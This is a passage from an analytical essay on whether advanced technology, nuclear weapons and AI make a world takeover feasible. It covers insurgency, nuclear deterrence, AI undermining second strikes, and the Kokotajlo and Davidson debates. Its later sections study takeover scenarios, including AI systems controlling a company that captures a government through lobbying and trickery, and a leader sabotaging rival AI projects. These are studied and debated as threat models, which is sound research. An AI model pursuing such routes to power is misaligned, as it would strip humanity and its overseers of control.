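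If the norm against conquest does collapse, it will become easier to tell how much it mattered. If more states then try to conquer their neighbours and mostly fail, that would suggest that weapons, nationalism or foreign help had been protecting weak states all along. If many of them succeed, the norm probably mattered more than Altman believes.

### Causes that follow from technology

A cause supports the idea of a technological turning point only if it would tend to appear wherever technology reached a similar level, whatever rulers believed. Some of the candidate causes meet this condition, and others depend on the politics of the 1900s.

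Cheap rifles and explosives are the cause that most clearly follows from the level of technology. In 1880, modern rifles were scarce and expensive for most people outside the industrial states. A century later, factories in many countries had made tens of millions of Kalashnikovs, which a new recruit could learn to use in days. Roadside bombs, often made from old artillery shells, caused about half of American combat deaths in Iraq. Industrial states had lost most of their advantage in the weapons that matter for fighting in villages, even though their lead in aircraft and satellites was larger than ever.

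Good rifles don't guarantee success. The Boers of South Africa had modern German rifles and were excellent shots, and they beat British units several times in 1899, but they lost the war. When they turned to guerrilla war, Britain burned their farms and moved their families into camps, where, Arreguín-Toft reports, as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died. Cheap weapons make an occupation harder, but an occupier can sometimes bear the added burden or shift it onto civilians. Guerrillas depend on civilians for food and information, so they also depend on the occupier limiting what it does to those civilians, and advanced technology doesn't ensure that it will.

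Nationalism probably results partly from technology. The philosopher Ernest Gellner argued in *Nations and Nationalism* (1983) that industrial economies need mass schooling in a common language, which teaches people to think of themselves as a nation. Lyall and Wilson's results fit his argument. They found that being a foreign occupier had no detectable effect on a state's chance of beating an insurgency before 1918, but cut that chance by more than half afterward. But occupier status is only a rough stand-in for nationalism, and mass literacy can't be essential, since about nine in ten of Algeria's Muslims could not read when the revolt against France began in 1954. A small educated leadership, with radio to reach everyone else, seems to have been enough.

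Mechanisation, like cheap rifles, comes from better technology, but it is a less permanent obstacle because the technology belongs to the occupier. An occupier who understands the problem can hire local police and send soldiers out on foot. Newer technology may even reverse the effect. Phone records, cameras and drones can give an army much of the information it used to get by buying grain. Lyall and Wilson's data end in 2005, before most of these tools were available.

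Whether insurgents get a foreign sponsor depends on politics. Lyall and Wilson find that in wars after 1917, weapons or money from abroad, together with a refuge in a neighbouring country, reduced the government's chance of winning more than any other factor they measured. Such support also helped insurgents before 1917. Cheaper transport makes arms easier to deliver, but sponsors, such as the two rich superpowers of the Cold War, help rebels because they are the conqueror's rivals, and rivals have existed at every level of technology.

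As a conqueror's share of the world rises, fewer states are left to sponsor rebels, just as outsiders become scarcer in Levine and Modica's model. Rebels in a world with one ruler would have no neighbouring country to hide in and nobody to send them missiles. The high failure rate of recent occupations therefore may not apply to a conqueror who has already beaten most other states.

Norms and impatient voters are also political causes. Lyall and Wilson found no clear effect of democracy over the whole period since 1800, though democracies did somewhat worse after 1945. Portugal, a poor dictatorship, kept fighting in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau until its own officers overthrew the government in 1974. Not having to answer to voters let it hold on for perhaps a decade longer than the democracies.

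### Does conquest still pay?

States may also have stopped conquering because it no longer made them richer. Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that multinational companies spread the making of one product over many countries, so an invader who captures a factory may not get the designs, the parts or the customers. Foreign investors would also stay away from a conquered country, and skilled people work badly under a repressive government. Taiwan's chip factories, for example, need Dutch machines, American software and Japanese chemicals, and would soon stop working without them. Brooks applies his argument mainly to the richest economies, and he doesn't claim that it protects a country whose wealth is oil.

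Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) found that a ruthless conqueror could extract a great deal from an industrial society, although many people had assumed that a modern economy is too complicated to run by force. The book examined industrial societies under occupation, including Western Europe under Nazi Germany. Modern economies produce a large surplus above what people need to live, and their banks, railways and tax offices make that surplus easier to collect. Most people under occupation kept working because they had families to feed.

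The case of France supports him. The economic historians Filippo Occhino, Kim Oosterlinck and Eugene White estimate that French payments to Germany came to more than a third of France's output in 1941 and about half in 1943. Germany thus got far more from France than it spent on occupying it. However, French output fell throughout the occupation, which lasted only four years, and a conqueror who takes half of a country's output can't expect much investment there. The Soviet Union controlled Eastern Europe for much longer. It stripped factories and took reparations after 1945, but by the 1970s it was selling its allies oil at well below the world price to keep them stable.

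Brooks and Liberman can both be right, because Liberman's cases come from before companies had spread production so widely. Germany could use French steel, coal and trucks as they were. Dispersed production needs cheap shipping and fast communications, so it is a result of technology and supports the case for a turning point. But it should protect countries best against a conqueror of moderate size, because one who held Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States would have the whole supply chain.

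Conquest may also have stopped paying because garrisons became more expensive, since their cost depends on wages in the conqueror's own country. In 2007 the United States spent about $130 billion on the war in Iraq, while the whole Iraqi economy produced about $90 billion. The United States would have lost money even if it had seized everything Iraq produced. Germany didn't have this problem in occupied France, because the French were nearly as productive as the Germans.

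A wide gap in productivity therefore makes conquest easier but harder to profit from. The East India Company avoided this problem by hiring Indian soldiers at Indian wages. An American army in Iraq could have done the same only if enough Iraqis had been willing to fight for it. According to MacDonald, the European empires were already running out of such people in their last decades.

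## The atomic monopoly and nuclear deterrence

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It also had the world's strongest navy, an undamaged economy that made about half of the world's manufactured goods, and troops in Germany and Japan. If a lead in one technology could ever have given a state control of the world, this was probably the time. The United States never tried, but the government's war plans and damage estimates help us judge what would have happened if it had.

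### A small and clumsy arsenal

The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official size of the arsenal by year. Gartner's figures in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* are higher, but the arsenal is small in both.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (Gartner) | Total explosive power, megatons (Department of Energy) |
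|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |
| 1950 | 299 | 369 | 9.53 |

In early 1947 the stockpile was probably unassembled parts for seven bombs. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, the first bombs were so heavy that only the largest bombers could carry them. A B-29 carried one, and in 1948 the air force had only about thirty B-29s that could carry an atomic bomb. Most would have needed bases in Britain, the Middle East or Okinawa to reach Soviet cities.

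American planners wanted more bombs than they had. In September 1945 they estimated that the United States needed at least 123, and preferably 466. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the bomb, thought this was excessive. The war plan in force in early 1949, called TROJAN, required 133 bombs for 70 Soviet cities, more than twice the official stockpile of 1948. The next plan listed 123 target areas, but the air force had enough information to attack only 60 of them.

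### What the bombs would have done

In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated the damage from TROJAN's opening attack, which would have lasted about 30 days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, the committee's report by Harmon, Rice and colleagues, predicted that the attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, kill up to 2.7 million people and injure another 4 million. The committee didn't think this would make the Soviet Union surrender. It expected that the attack would probably make most Soviet people resent the United States and become more willing to fight. It also thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe and the Middle East, though the army would weaken later as it ran short of fuel.

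Harmon and colleagues also made the generous assumption that every bomb would reach its target area. However, their committee included naval officers, who had a reason to play down the bomb while the navy and air force were fighting over money for bombers. But air force officers signed the report too, and the committee still wanted to use atomic bombs early in any war because nothing else could do so much damage so fast.

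In the discussion for Grace's reading group, one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities with its first few bombs and building more while the Soviet Union was in disarray. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived the loss of a large part of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. He thought that losing a few more cities would only have given it a reason to overrun the rest of Europe.

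The committee's estimates mostly support the reply. About 27 million Soviet people died in the Second World War, ten times the highest estimate of deaths from TROJAN's opening attack. By late 1942 Germany had occupied land that once produced more than half of Soviet coal and steel. But the comparison makes the Soviet Union look somewhat tougher than it would have been in 1949, because in 1942 it was receiving food and trucks from the United States, which would have been its enemy in 1949. American bomb production was also rising, from 123 in 1949 to 264 in 1950.

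The United States might well have won a long war against the Soviet Union, but it would probably have lost Western Europe for a time. After winning, it would have had to govern the Soviet Union or leave that to someone else. By the rule of thumb of 20 soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, occupying a hostile Soviet population of about 180 million would have taken 3.6 million soldiers. The entire American armed forces had about 1.6 million people in 1949.

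### Keeping the monopoly without an occupation

A better version of the claim is that the United States only had to stop other countries from building a bomb while its own stockpile grew, and didn't need to occupy them.

The United States first tried to prevent the spread of atomic weapons by agreement. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage every uranium mine and every plant that could make material for bombs. Its inspectors could go anywhere, and no great power could veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would give up its own bombs once the system was working.

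The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with all countries destroying their bombs before agreeing on controls. Each plan required the other side to take the first large risk. Under the Baruch Plan, Soviet scientists would have stopped work while the United States still had bombs and the knowledge to make more. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its lead before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none in December 1946, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan was never carried out.

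Some people then proposed getting the same result by force. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested in the late 1940s that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. In 1950 the US Navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called publicly for a war to compel cooperation for peace, and the government disowned his speech.

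Such a threat might have worked, but the United States didn't know where all the Soviet atomic plants were or how long its monopoly would last. In mid-1949 the Central Intelligence Agency thought the first Soviet bomb would most likely come in 1953. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949, and the Americans learned of the test from radioactive dust in the air.

The atomic monopoly also gave the United States little influence over Soviet policy. Stalin tightened his control of Eastern Europe and in June 1948 blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29s to Britain as a warning, but those aircraft couldn't carry atomic bombs. Stalin lifted the blockade eleven months later, after an airlift had kept the city supplied.

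The best time for an American attack may have come after the monopoly ended. By 1955 the United States had 2,422 nuclear weapons, some of them hydrogen bombs. The Soviet Union had perhaps 200, and few of its bombers could reach America. In 1953 President Eisenhower wondered in a private memo whether duty to future generations might require a war at the most favourable moment. The next year he told a group of officers that victory would leave the territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok without government or communications, and asked what anyone would do with it.

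By the mid-1950s, the United States could probably have destroyed the Soviet Union as a functioning state, at the risk of losing several of its own cities and much of Europe. It is much less clear that it could have ruled what was left. Another actor with such a lead might not have shown the same restraint. A member of Grace's group pointed out that a government would probably refuse a gamble with a 50% chance of world hegemony and a 50% chance of destruction, but that a less cautious actor might accept it.

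### Why a much stronger state can't conquer a nuclear one

Before nuclear weapons, a state usually had to defeat its enemy's army before it could destroy the enemy's cities, so a state whose army had been beaten could do little to punish the winner. A state with a secure second strike, meaning it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, can destroy the attacker's cities even if it loses every battle.

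Suppose the defender has n missiles, and each has a chance p of surviving the attack and hitting a city. The attacker can expect to lose n × p cities, and his chance of losing none is

(1 − p)ⁿ,

if the missiles' fates are independent. With 100 missiles and a p of 1%, he loses one city on average and has a 63% chance of losing at least one. To be 99% sure of losing none, he has to stop each missile with a probability of 99.99%. In reality the missiles' fates are not independent. If the attacker misses one submarine, all its missiles survive together, so he may lose nothing or lose far more than one city.

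His wealth, population and army don't appear in the formula, and they help him only if they reduce p almost to zero. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989) that this changed what military superiority can achieve, because even the stronger side can't protect itself. Disputes between nuclear states then depend more on which side cares more about the issue and will run the greater risk. Kenneth Waltz was more optimistic, arguing in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) that even a small arsenal deters attack, since no attacker can be sure of destroying all of it, and that a slow spread of nuclear weapons might make the world more peaceful.

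In a 2025 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives North Korea as an example. The combined economies of the United States and South Korea are about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can't make North Korea do much against its will.

The secure second strike is the strongest reason to think that takeover became harder at a high level of technology, and it doesn't depend on a coalition. A lone state that has one is about as dangerous to a conqueror who holds 95% of the world as to one who holds 10%. He also couldn't overwhelm that state with numbers at the end, as he could in the earlier model of a conqueror against everyone else. If there are eight other nuclear states and he has an independent 90% chance of disarming each, his chance of disarming all eight is only about 43%.

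The historical record broadly supports Jervis and Waltz, though with more exceptions than some of their supporters suggest. The historian Martin van Creveld, in *War in Complex Environments*, says that wherever nuclear weapons appeared, even in small numbers, the result was peace or at least stalemate. He counts four armed conflicts for China in the 15 years before it had the bomb and only one afterwards, in Vietnam in 1979. But his count leaves out China's border fighting with the Soviet Union in 1969, when both sides had nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons also didn't stop Egypt and Syria from attacking Israel in 1973, when it probably had the bomb, or Ukraine from sending troops into Russia's Kursk region in 2024.

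In these cases the attackers sought limited gains. A nuclear threat is believable when a state's survival is at stake, but much less so over a border village. A patient conqueror might therefore take small pieces, each too minor to justify nuclear war. This strategy could work for a while, but the defender has more reason to retaliate as the losses approach what it needs to survive.

Most countries have no nuclear weapons, so they depend on another country's. Van Creveld doubts that an American promise to protect Munich, even if it meant losing New York, was ever fully believable, though nobody dared to test it. Nuclear weapons also can't stop a state from collapsing from within. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands when it broke up in 1991.

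### Lieber and Press

All of this depends on the second strike being secure. Keir Lieber and Daryl Press have argued since 2006 that it is often less secure than Jervis and Waltz assumed, because missiles have become more accurate and sensors are better at finding targets.

*The End of MAD?* (2006), whose title refers to mutual assured destruction, modelled a surprise American attack on Russia and concluded that it would have a good chance of destroying every Russian nuclear weapon that could reach the United States. Russia had 58% fewer intercontinental missiles and 80% fewer missile submarines than the Soviet Union had in its last years. Its remaining submarines were mostly in port, and its warning radars had gaps in their coverage.

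*The New Era of Counterforce* (2017) estimates how likely one American warhead was to destroy a hardened missile silo. The last two columns apply these estimates to a hypothetical attack on 200 silos with two warheads for each, assuming that the warheads succeed or fail independently.

| American missile | Chance of destroying a silo, 1985 | Chance of destroying a silo, 2017 | Silos left, 1985 | Silos left, 2017 |
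|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based | 54% | 74% | 42 | 14 |
| Submarine-launched | 9% | 80% | 166 | 8 |

Eight surviving missiles could still destroy eight cities or more. But an attacker who can see which silos survived can fire at them again, so better sensors and better accuracy reinforce each other. Accuracy also lets him use smaller warheads, and a leader might then order an attack he would never order with large ones. In one scenario, an attack on five North Korean nuclear sites kills two to three million people with large warheads and fewer than 100 with small ones.

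Critics of Lieber and Press answer that defenders will adapt. Since 2006 Russia has built new submarines and more truck-mounted missiles, and China has dug more than 300 new silos and increased its arsenal to around 600 warheads. These changes have made a disarming attack on either country harder. Lieber and Press could fairly reply that states wouldn't spend so much on protecting their arsenals if it were easy. A small arsenal can become vulnerable if its owner stops improving it, so Waltz was probably too confident that a few weapons would remain enough.

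A nuclear lead is also hard to keep. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) observes that the Soviet Union eventually matched every major American advance, from the hydrogen bomb to longer-range missiles. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States tracked Soviet submarines better than people realised at the time, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic, but it never came close to being able to find them all.

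### Could AI undo the second strike?

Artificial intelligence might speed up the trends that Lieber and Press describe. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib 2025) asks whether AI that matches human abilities would break nuclear deterrence. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could break it. Pimpale writes that if one side could destroy the other's nuclear forces in a surprise attack, a war between great powers could begin and end within hours.

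Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, are more doubtful. In the 80,000 Hours interview, they describe three ways to defeat a second strike: destroy all the weapons, stop the order to launch them, or shoot down the missiles in flight.

To destroy all the nuclear weapons, the attacker has to hit silos, trucks and submarines at nearly the same moment. AI should help most with finding the trucks, since governments already collect more satellite pictures and intercepted signals than analysts can review. Defenders can respond cheaply by hanging netting over roads, deploying decoys or using faster trucks. Submarines are much harder to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. AI could combine faint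 signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but defenders can jam those sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys.

Stopping the launch order may be the most promising way to prevent retaliation, because the attacker could use AI to break into computer networks. But the American command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries' command bunkers lie 700 metres underground. A cyberattack might also only delay retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions in case the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system to launch its missiles if its leaders were dead. Rodriguez recorded the interview in November 2025, and its judgements about cyberattacks will probably go out of date fastest.

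Missile defence has to identify warheads travelling at about 20 times the speed of sound, often among decoys, in less than half an hour. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence wouldn't stop a nuclear torpedo or a bomb smuggled into a port.

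An attacker can't rehearse a disarming strike against the real targets. He can practise finding one submarine, but not sinking a rival's whole submarine fleet while destroying its silos and cutting its communications. If he tests a cyberattack on the real command network, the defender may notice and think a nuclear attack has begun. He can use a simulation instead, but it leaves out whatever the defender has hidden from him.

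A very capable AI would not fully solve this problem, because the leader also has to trust it. Suppose it reports a 99.9% chance of success, but the leader thinks there is a 10% chance that its estimate is worthless. To the leader, the risk of failure is then close to 10%, not 0.1%, and the AI can't remove that doubt by reporting a higher chance of success.

Perhaps the attacker doesn't need complete success. Some American strategists think limiting the damage from a nuclear war is worthwhile even if some missiles get through, since losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Others reply that losing even a few cities would be too terrible for any leader to risk. Winter-Levy treats this as a political question that technology can't settle. Much would depend on what a leader expected to lose by waiting. A leader who feared that a rival would soon dominate the world might accept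 a risk he would normally reject.

If AI improves faster than defenders can adapt, an attacker's chances may also be unusually good for a short time. Defenders can see a new network of ocean sensors and respond to it, but they may not notice that a rival has become much better at analysing pictures it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani still expect armies and governments to need time to turn such a breakthrough into a plan they would dare to use, though they admit that very fast progress could change their conclusion.

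To coerce a rival without attacking, a state would have to convince the rival that its weapons were vulnerable. The state could prove this by naming their locations, but the rival would then move them. Without proof, the rival might not believe the threat. A government that feared its weapons were vulnerable might still give junior officers the authority to launch them, which would make an accidental war more likely.

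### Destroying the world and ruling it

The total explosive power of American nuclear weapons grew from 0.04 megatons in 1945 to about 20,500 in 1960, roughly 500,000 times as much. The ability to rule other countries didn't grow nearly as fast. A conqueror who wants taxes, soldiers or factories loses them when he destroys the cities that supply them. Harmon and colleagues already expected atomic bombing to make the peace harder to manage.

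The political theorist Daniel Deudney has stressed that nuclear weapons make it easier to destroy the world but harder to rule it. Several governments can each do enormous damage, and none can reliably protect itself from the others. A world empire is therefore less likely, but the world is not necessarily safer, because a nuclear war could kill people in every country without any side winning.

Deudney's *Bounding Power* (2007) argues that a world of fully independent nuclear states is too dangerous, and that a world government with unchecked power would be dangerous too. He prefers agreements that limit every state's ability to use nuclear weapons without giving any one state control. The Baruch Plan was an early attempt at something similar, and it failed largely because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union would be the first to give up its protection.

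## How large a technological lead would be enough

The United States was four years ahead in atomic weapons but couldn't have controlled the world with them. A lead of the same length might give a larger advantage in a technology that advances faster. People who worry about advanced AI have tried to estimate how far ahead a country or company would need to be to take over the world, and the best-known answer is that the necessary lead has been shrinking since the Industrial Revolution.

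### From thirty years to four months

Kokotajlo thinks that for much of history, a state could have a 30-year technological lead over everyone else and still be too weak to conquer the world. An army of 1230 had much the same weapons as an army of 1200. After industrialisation, 30 years made a far bigger difference. He argues that iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and that a squadron of fighter planes could shoot down as many planes built 30 years earlier as its ammunition allowed.

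He expressed such gaps in Elo points, the rating system that chess players use. A player who is d points ahead can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a win. A lead of 400 points therefore means odds of about 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 means 100 to 1. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than Poland, and that the Axis powers of 1941 were about 300 points weaker than the rest of the world combined, which would give them a 15% chance of winning. He also guessed that the Germany of 1939, moved back in time, would have been about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910.

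None of these ratings is based on data, and a single number for a country's strength leaves out distance and supply. One reader objected that the Germany of 1939 depended on imported fuel and materials, and that the world of 1910 couldn't have provided enough of them, so its tanks would soon have stopped. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have overrun western Europe before its economy collapsed, then used the industry there. The reader doubted that European industry in 1910 made enough steel and fuel for this. Most of the world's oil at the time came from the United States and Russia, which Germany would have had to reach first.

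The same reader suggested the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real example of a roughly thirty-year gap, since most of the country's serious weapons dated from the Soviet war of the 1980s. That lead was enough for the United States to overthrow the government in about two months, but not enough to hold the country, and it lost the war twenty years later.

Kokotajlo then applied the thirty-year figure to AI. Christiano had said he expected the future to be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At those speeds, 30 years of progress would take between a little under four months and three years. Technology companies are often that far ahead of their competitors. Kokotajlo concluded that even if AI improved gradually and in many places at once, there was at least a 30% chance that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

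This conversion works only if everything that matters in a war speeds up by the same factor. Suppose AI research runs 100 times faster but factories and shipyards run only twice as fast. A four-month lead would then equal more than thirty years of software progress at the old pace, but only about eight months of shipbuilding.

### Two cars on a ramp

The usual objection to Kokotajlo's conclusion was that no project could out-innovate the rest of the world combined. He answered with a simple model in which the leading project doesn't have to. Every project can use published ideas and keep some of its own secret. If there are 1,000 public ideas, and the leader has 100 secret ones while its nearest rival has 10, the leader can use 1,100 ideas and the rival 1,010. The rest of the world may discover far more in total, but no single rival has as many ideas to use. If having more ideas helps a project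 find new ones, the leader's advantage grows.

In early 2021, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage), he withdrew part of the argument because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars speed up on a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other, the distance between them grows, but the second car still reaches every point three seconds after the first. The leader is in the same position if every project keeps all its discoveries secret. If most of the leader's progress comes from public ideas, its lead in time shrinks. Public ideas act like a strong wind pushing both cars, so their speed rises a lot while the distance between them grows only a little.

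An example with invented numbers shows the mistake. Suppose the public stock grows by 10 ideas a year and the leader has 30 secret ideas. The leader is three years ahead, because the others would need that long to find as many. If everyone's progress speeds up tenfold, the same 30 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months.

But the lead needed for a takeover shrinks too. Thirty years at the old pace produces 300 ideas, and so does three years at ten times the pace. The leader is therefore 30 ideas ahead and needs to be 300 ahead, both before and after the speed-up. A reader asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to take over shouldn't depend on ideas rather than years, and he agreed that a better model would probably work that way.

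To reach 300 secret ideas, the leader has to find another 270. In Kokotajlo's example, the leader makes a tenth of its new discoveries itself and takes the rest from the public stock, so the public stock would grow by 2,430 ideas in the meantime. That would take 243 years at the old pace and about two and a half years at 100 times that pace. If the leader made 30% of its discoveries itself, it would take 63 years at the old pace and less than eight months at the faster one. Kokotajlo guesses that 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start would probably be enough for a company.

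Faster progress helps the leader because a secret is much easier to keep for eight months than for 63 years. Britain tried to keep its textile machinery secret during the Industrial Revolution, but emigrants memorised the designs and took them abroad. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States did. Kokotajlo expects spying and leaks to speed up much less than research, since they depend on people working their way into organisations. He thinks a decisive lead is probably more likely with AI than with earlier technologies.

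Kokotajlo therefore kept his claims that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough and that leads of this size are common. He withdrew his claim that the leader had a good chance of keeping such a lead through several years of rapid progress. A reader thought the main argument still held. Kokotajlo disagreed, saying the corrected argument led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because a decisive lead becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. He also admitted he was confused, because his model now implied that takeovers were unlikely, while his reading of history suggested they had happened often.

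### Countries, companies and capture

The review quotes Christiano as saying that a major world power could pull ahead of the others and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time if progress sped up. He doubted that a company could do the same.

Christiano's reason was that a company that keeps its inventions to itself earns less than one that sells them, and in a fast-growing economy it soon falls behind. Suppose a secretive project has a fixed budget of $10 billion a year, while a competitor starts with the same budget, sells its technology and doubles its spending every six months. After three years the competitor spends $640 billion a year. To have more computing power than everyone else combined, a project would need a large share of the world's spending, and Christiano thought something so big would be better described as a coalition of states.

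Two replies weaken this argument without refuting it. First, a company can sell the use of an AI system without revealing how it works, as Google earns money from its search engine without publishing the code. Second, a government doesn't need to sell anything, because it can tax the companies that do and spend the money on a secret project. The second reply mostly supports Christiano's view that the dangerous actor would be a state.

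Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the thirty-year figure came from great powers, which were already a sizeable fraction of the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth of the world economy, and would have to double about 17 times to match it. Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to who can take over, since Cortés started with far less than a hundred-thousandth of Mexico's income. He guessed that even the Estonia of 2020, moved back to 1920, could probably have conquered the world. That seems doubtful, because Estonia has no fighter aircraft and imports most of its advanced weapons, so it would soon run out of things it couldn't replace.

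His better answer is that small groups often gain control of large ones from within. He imagines a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, all improved by its technology, rather than fighting a war against the United States. He usually assumes that AI systems have already taken over the company. If this can happen, the company needs a lead over its own government in persuasion and planning, not in weapons. It would also gain control of an army, a tax system and a nuclear arsenal that it could never have built.

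But governments also take over companies. Even the East India Company, which had many friends in Parliament, lost all its territory to the British Crown in 1858. A government doesn't need better technology to tax a company, break it up or arrest its managers. Kokotajlo's scenario requires officials not to notice, or not to mind, until they can no longer act. He came to think that the moment when others can no longer prevent a takeover matters more than the moment when one actor could win a war.

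### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, published Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* in 2025. Davidson considers one way a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. He imagines that someone has built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the work people can do, and asks what would happen if one country's economy then grew so much faster than the others that it produced nearly everything.

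At present this doesn't happen, because countries' growth rates don't depend much on their size. If two economies each grow by 3% a year, one that starts out eight times as large stays eight times as large. AGI could change this by letting a country turn its output into more workers. More output would buy more AI systems and robots, which would produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. In Davidson's illustration, an economy of size Y₀ reaches

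Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

after t years, where k is a constant. Its growth rate at any moment is k times its current size, so a bigger economy grows faster.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has 60% of world output and the rest of the world, trading as a single bloc, has 40%. If k is 0.0005, the leader initially grows 3% a year and the bloc 2%.

| Year | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
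|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

Most of the change comes at the end, when the leader's output is growing 300% a year. The formula reaches infinity a few months later, so it can describe a real economy only until technology or raw materials run short. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

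A country needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else. The United States produces about a quarter, and if it stopped trading, the other three-quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it by the same formula. Davidson thinks the leader in AI could pass half. Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the ratio would go from 25 to 75 to 200 to 75, which would give the United States about 73% of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

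No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Davidson imagines a break in trade that temporarily cuts every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of total output and would pull ahead. It could also threaten a break to get better terms, or reduce its trade gradually.

The objection he takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader. Poorer countries often grow faster than rich ones because they can adopt technology that others developed, as Japan and China did. In the example above, suppose that copying keeps the rest of the world four months behind the leader. In year 33, the rest of the world's output would be 3,000 instead of 118, and the leader's share would be 67% instead of 98%.

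AGI might also spread production abroad. American companies would have plenty of AI to do mental work, but most of the world's factories, machines and human workers are in other countries. An American AI system might teach German workers to build robots in a German factory, which would leave the robots in Germany. If several American companies competed for this business, the factory's owners could keep much of the profit. To keep production from spreading this way, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales.

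Davidson concludes that a leading country could probably outgrow the rest if it made a strong, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doesn't know whether it would make that effort. He thinks the most likely case is an American-led bloc that extends its existing limits on chip exports to authoritarian states. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also try.

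The members of such a bloc would have to trust one another. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. A member that foresaw this might prefer that no bloc form. A similar fear makes allies desert a state that grows too strong. A shared ideology, or some reliable way to bind the members, could overcome their fear of being left behind.

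Kokotajlo thought copying would be less of a problem for the leader. A company that alone had AI far beyond human ability could keep its best technology for itself and sell only the second best. If a supplier refused to cooperate, the company could buy the supplier, hire away its staff or steal its data. Davidson answered with the example of ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Some of ASML's secrets are on computers with no internet connection and others are in its engineers' heads, and working around the firm would take months. ASML could wait those months and then do business with the second-best AI company. Davidson conceded that the leader would be much safer if it sabotaged every rival that was about to catch up.

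The two also disagreed about how fast a company could build things. The world's factories, machines and other productive capital are worth about $400 trillion. To exceed that in the nine months before a rival caught up, a company that started with $1 trillion would need to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, as Davidson had estimated for the period just after AGI, the company would have about $1.7 trillion. Kokotajlo put the chance that superhuman AI could build self-reproducing industry within about three months between 5% and 50%. Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

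Both mostly leave out what frightened governments would do. Davidson says he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop a country from outgrowing them. That is a large omission, because some of those countries have nuclear weapons.

### Does a head start grow or shrink?

Sytsma (2026) turned this debate into a model of competition between a leading bloc and a follower in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The model tracks the gap between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and computer hardware. Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, better AI encourages wider use, and the extra income pays for more hardware.

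Leaving out hardware and the original head start, the core of the model is two equations. If x is the gap in quality and z is the gap in use,

change in x = β × z − a × x

change in z = ρ × x − b × z.

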